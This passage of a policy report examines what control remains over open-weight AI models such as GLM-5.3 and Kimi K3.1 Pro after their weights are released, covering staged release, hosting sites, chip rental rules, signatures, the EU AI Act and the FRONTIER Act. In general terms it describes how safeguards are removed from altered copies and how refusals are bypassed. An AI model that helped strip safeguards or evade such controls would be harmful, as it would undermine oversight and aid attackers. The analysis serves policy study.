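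On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Perplexity's users could keep shopping with the assistant. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, and Amazon can still pursue its lawsuit in the San Francisco court where it began. The ruling also did not decide that Amazon must make its site work for agents.

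Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Despite Perplexity's role, the court treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a shopper who runs an open-weight agent at home, because no AI company takes part in the visit. Amazon would also have no company like Perplexity to sue, so it would have to recognise the agent among its ordinary customers and block it, or act against the shopper.

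## What can still be controlled after weights are released

An agent that a shopper runs at home to shop on Amazon relies on the work of several parties. A developer published the model's weights, a website hosted them, programmers wrote the agent software, and a cloud company may have rented out the chips. Each of them can limit what people do with the model, but only while they have it or while people depend on their service.

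### The developer's decision

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it has full control and can test the model, delay it, weaken it or keep it private. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, sort models into three zones. In the green zone, even altered copies would pose an acceptable risk, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted researchers, or offer it only through its own service while testing continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its release, the developer can do little, and other people have to limit the damage.

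Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 roughly as the yellow zone prescribes. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that only these partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive hacking functions at first. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks but released them on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modified or used the model after the release.

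During those three weeks, Z.ai had much the same power over GLM-5.3 as Anthropic has over Claude, and could still cancel the release if a tester found something alarming. The partners could search their own software for flaws before attackers had the model. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects, and claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A browser company that updates its product every week can repair a flaw and ship the fix within three weeks, but the Plex attacks showed that many people take longer than that to install a fix.

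The delay could not make GLM-5.3's safeguards permanent, and other developers published altered copies within days of the launch. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" even after Z.ai's extra tests. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the companies' strongest hacking models, but Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights.

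A developer can also set conditions in a licence. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released a model with 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence. The full GLM-5.3 reportedly has 700 billion, so those terms may apply only to a smaller version. Some licences, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, set extra conditions for very large companies. Such terms mainly affect who makes money from a model, since large companies have lawyers to check them but criminals can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade it.

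### Hosting sites and altered copies

Most people get published weights from a site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. These sites can delete a model or scan its files for malicious code. Hugging Face also lets developers require users to log in, accept conditions and wait for approval before downloading. Tse and colleagues think hosting sites are the natural place to check users' identities, because developers no longer deal with users directly.

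But when someone alters a model and uploads it again, the original conditions often disappear. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, according to what they can do with a model:

- Ordinary users can copy a published trick for getting past refusals.
- Skilled developers can retrain or edit a model on one machine.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agent software around it.
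- The best-resourced attackers have computing power and expertise comparable to the developer's.

Ordinary users can download versions of GLM-5.3 that a professional team has altered, so hosting sites that restrict only the original do little to keep those users from getting an unprotected version.

Security testers use altered copies of released models in simulated attacks, so deleting every altered copy would take tools away from them. But keeping them means an attacker doesn't have to make one.

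Hosting sites can try to recognise a renamed model by tracing its origin from its weights, or by looking for a watermark that the developer hid in the weights and that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues concede that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Someone who cannot find an altered model on one site can also try another or get the files from a person who has them, so deletion mainly affects people who would not look that hard.

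### Companies that rent out models and chips

GLM-5.3's 700 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so even the compressed model needs at least three H200 chips. Most people who want to use it must therefore pay for access to the model or rent the chips to run it.

A hosting company that sells access to an open-weight model can apply much the same service safeguards as the provider of a closed model, but it may choose not to. None of the services that Epoch AI used to attack Firefox stopped the work. If one company refuses a customer, the customer can go to another or rent servers and run the model there.

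Governments have started to require some data centres to identify their customers, though mainly to limit model training. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify the end users. Suppliers also need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

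An attacker needs only sixteen chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, far below that threshold. To catch the attacker through chip rentals, a government would also have to check many ordinary businesses, and it would still miss anyone running a small model at home.

### Agent software and its operator

Safer default settings in agent software, such as making the agent ask before it deletes anything, protect operators who make mistakes. But an operator who wants to cause harm can change the code or leave the agent's requests unsigned.

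Once the weights are on a private machine, the operator has the most direct control. In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia write that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" when an organisation has the weights, so the organisation may have to supply its own. They recommend that businesses filter requests and replies, limit who can use the model and how often, and have people oversee it. A business can update these controls faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model. It should also watch for new variants of its model and newly reported weaknesses.

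A hospital that uses Claude pays Anthropic to do some of this work. If it runs Qwen on its own servers, it has to find staff to do it or go without. Microsoft and Nvidia gain from demand for open models, while the businesses that run those models bear the cost of following the two companies' advice.

### What a signature proves

Microsoft and Nvidia tell businesses to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Cryptographic signing makes this possible:

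1. The developer puts the model's files through a calculation that produces a short code, called a hash. If anyone changes even one weight, the hash will almost certainly be different.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key and publishes the matching public key.
3. After downloading the files, the user calculates their hash and uses the public key to check that it matches the one the developer signed.

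A valid signature shows that the user has the files the developer signed, as long as nobody has stolen the private key and the user has the right public key. It doesn't show how the model behaves. If Z.ai signed GLM-5.3, the signature would be valid even though the model can build exploits. Someone who removed the safeguards could sign the altered copy with their own key, and that signature would be valid too.

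Many people who run a model at home use a version that someone else has quantised, or compressed. Quantisation changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer matches them, and the user has to trust whoever made the smaller version. Microsoft and Nvidia advise businesses to treat a missing signature as an unresolved risk. Signatures help a careful business avoid a tampered model, but they don't hinder an attacker who wants one.

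### The EU's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts developers from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so Moonshot's conditions for large companies may disqualify Kimi K3.1 Pro.

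The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Above that level, developers of open models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as developers of closed models do.

Whether a particular model crosses the threshold can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, which puts training at six calculations per active weight for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active weights, so it would reach 10²⁵ after this many tokens:

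10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion

Developers of large open models have reported training on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the European threshold.

Some of the Act's duties are hard to carry out after release. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to users because open models are difficult to monitor. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would remove only the developer's own files.

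Under European rules, someone who changes a model enough to significantly affect its abilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, according to Tse and colleagues. A European company that extensively retrains GLM-5.3 could therefore take on a provider's duties. The same rule could apply to someone who anonymously uploads an altered copy, but officials would first have to find them.

### The FRONTIER Act

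The United States has no comparable federal law. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its duties depend on how much computing a developer used and how much money it earns and spends:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
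| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register, and have an annual audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed independent organisation assess its safety measures |

The bill's definitions make no exception for open weights. Deployment means making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. By the time it deploys a model, the developer would have to publish a report that includes its risk assessment results. The bill also lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new report. A developer that sells access to a model and publishes the weights weeks later, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, might therefore have to report twice. Giving a model to partners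 mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so Z.ai's partner stage probably would not have required a report.

But the bill probably wouldn't cover most of today's open models. By the same rule of thumb, K3.1 Pro would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after training on 160 trillion tokens, several times what developers usually report. Mowshowitz describes an early objection that a regulator could move the thresholds to attack open models. The bill allows the regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, only to raise them. Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

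For a model that does qualify, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. An order could prevent a release if issued beforehand, but after the release it could only make the developer stop distributing the files.

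The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The revised version would require more incident reporting and let states keep stricter AI laws. None of the changes they describe is specifically about open weights. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

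### Chinese models in Washington and Beijing

The US government has discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since at least 2025, when the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. In July 2026, officials were weighing security warnings and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any of the open-weight developers over distillation.

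In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cites Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. It was unclear how much support the plan had. Disclosure is meant to embarrass companies into changing suppliers, and it might work on some, but it would not make Qwen less available to attackers.

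China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers of advanced models. TC260, a national standards committee, has since published guidance on open models. The committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Criminals can ignore a list of prohibited uses, just as they can ignore a licence. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October could have a much greater effect if they stopped Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models.

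### Do rules bind only careful developers?

The main objection to all these rules is that careful developers will follow them while foreign or anonymous ones publish anyway. The American order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June gives this objection some support. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the restriction created an opening for Chinese rivals. A rule meant to limit access to a safeguarded model may have encouraged some customers to use a less protected one.

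A common argument is that governments need to control only the few organisations that can train the most capable models. A shortage of chips may limit how many Chinese companies can compete, but it has not kept them far behind. In June Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Less than three months later, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 appeared, about four months behind the leading American models in hacking.

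The new chip threshold shows how much more computation it takes to train a model than to tamper with one. Suppose 330 chips each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about the speed of an H200, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would take them about 2.4 years. The same chips could do the 2,200 hours of processing behind Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 in under seven hours, if the work divides evenly among them. An anonymous group could therefore easily alter a leading model but would struggle to train one from scratch.

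The objection is right about models that are already public, because too many people can copy and alter them. It is weaker against rules for the next, more capable model, which only a few developers can train. But those rules would work only if the governments with power over these developers enforced them.

Cheaper training would weaken the reply. Better methods might let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips, and the developer could copy some of a competitor's work through distillation. Anthropic reported in October that others had sent Claude large numbers of requests to extract its reasoning. According to Zhou, the company responded by preventing users from editing conversation history, which makes such reasoning harder to collect.

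Chip controls also depend on enforcement. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet been shipped. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China, until 23 November.

The chip controls may also make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. China's foreign ministry said the November rule broke earlier agreements between the two countries and promised to defend Chinese interests. Amodei wants the United States to restrict chip sales, but he also wants China to join a global system for testing models before release. If Beijing treats the restrictions as hostile, it may be less willing to apply those tests to companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot.
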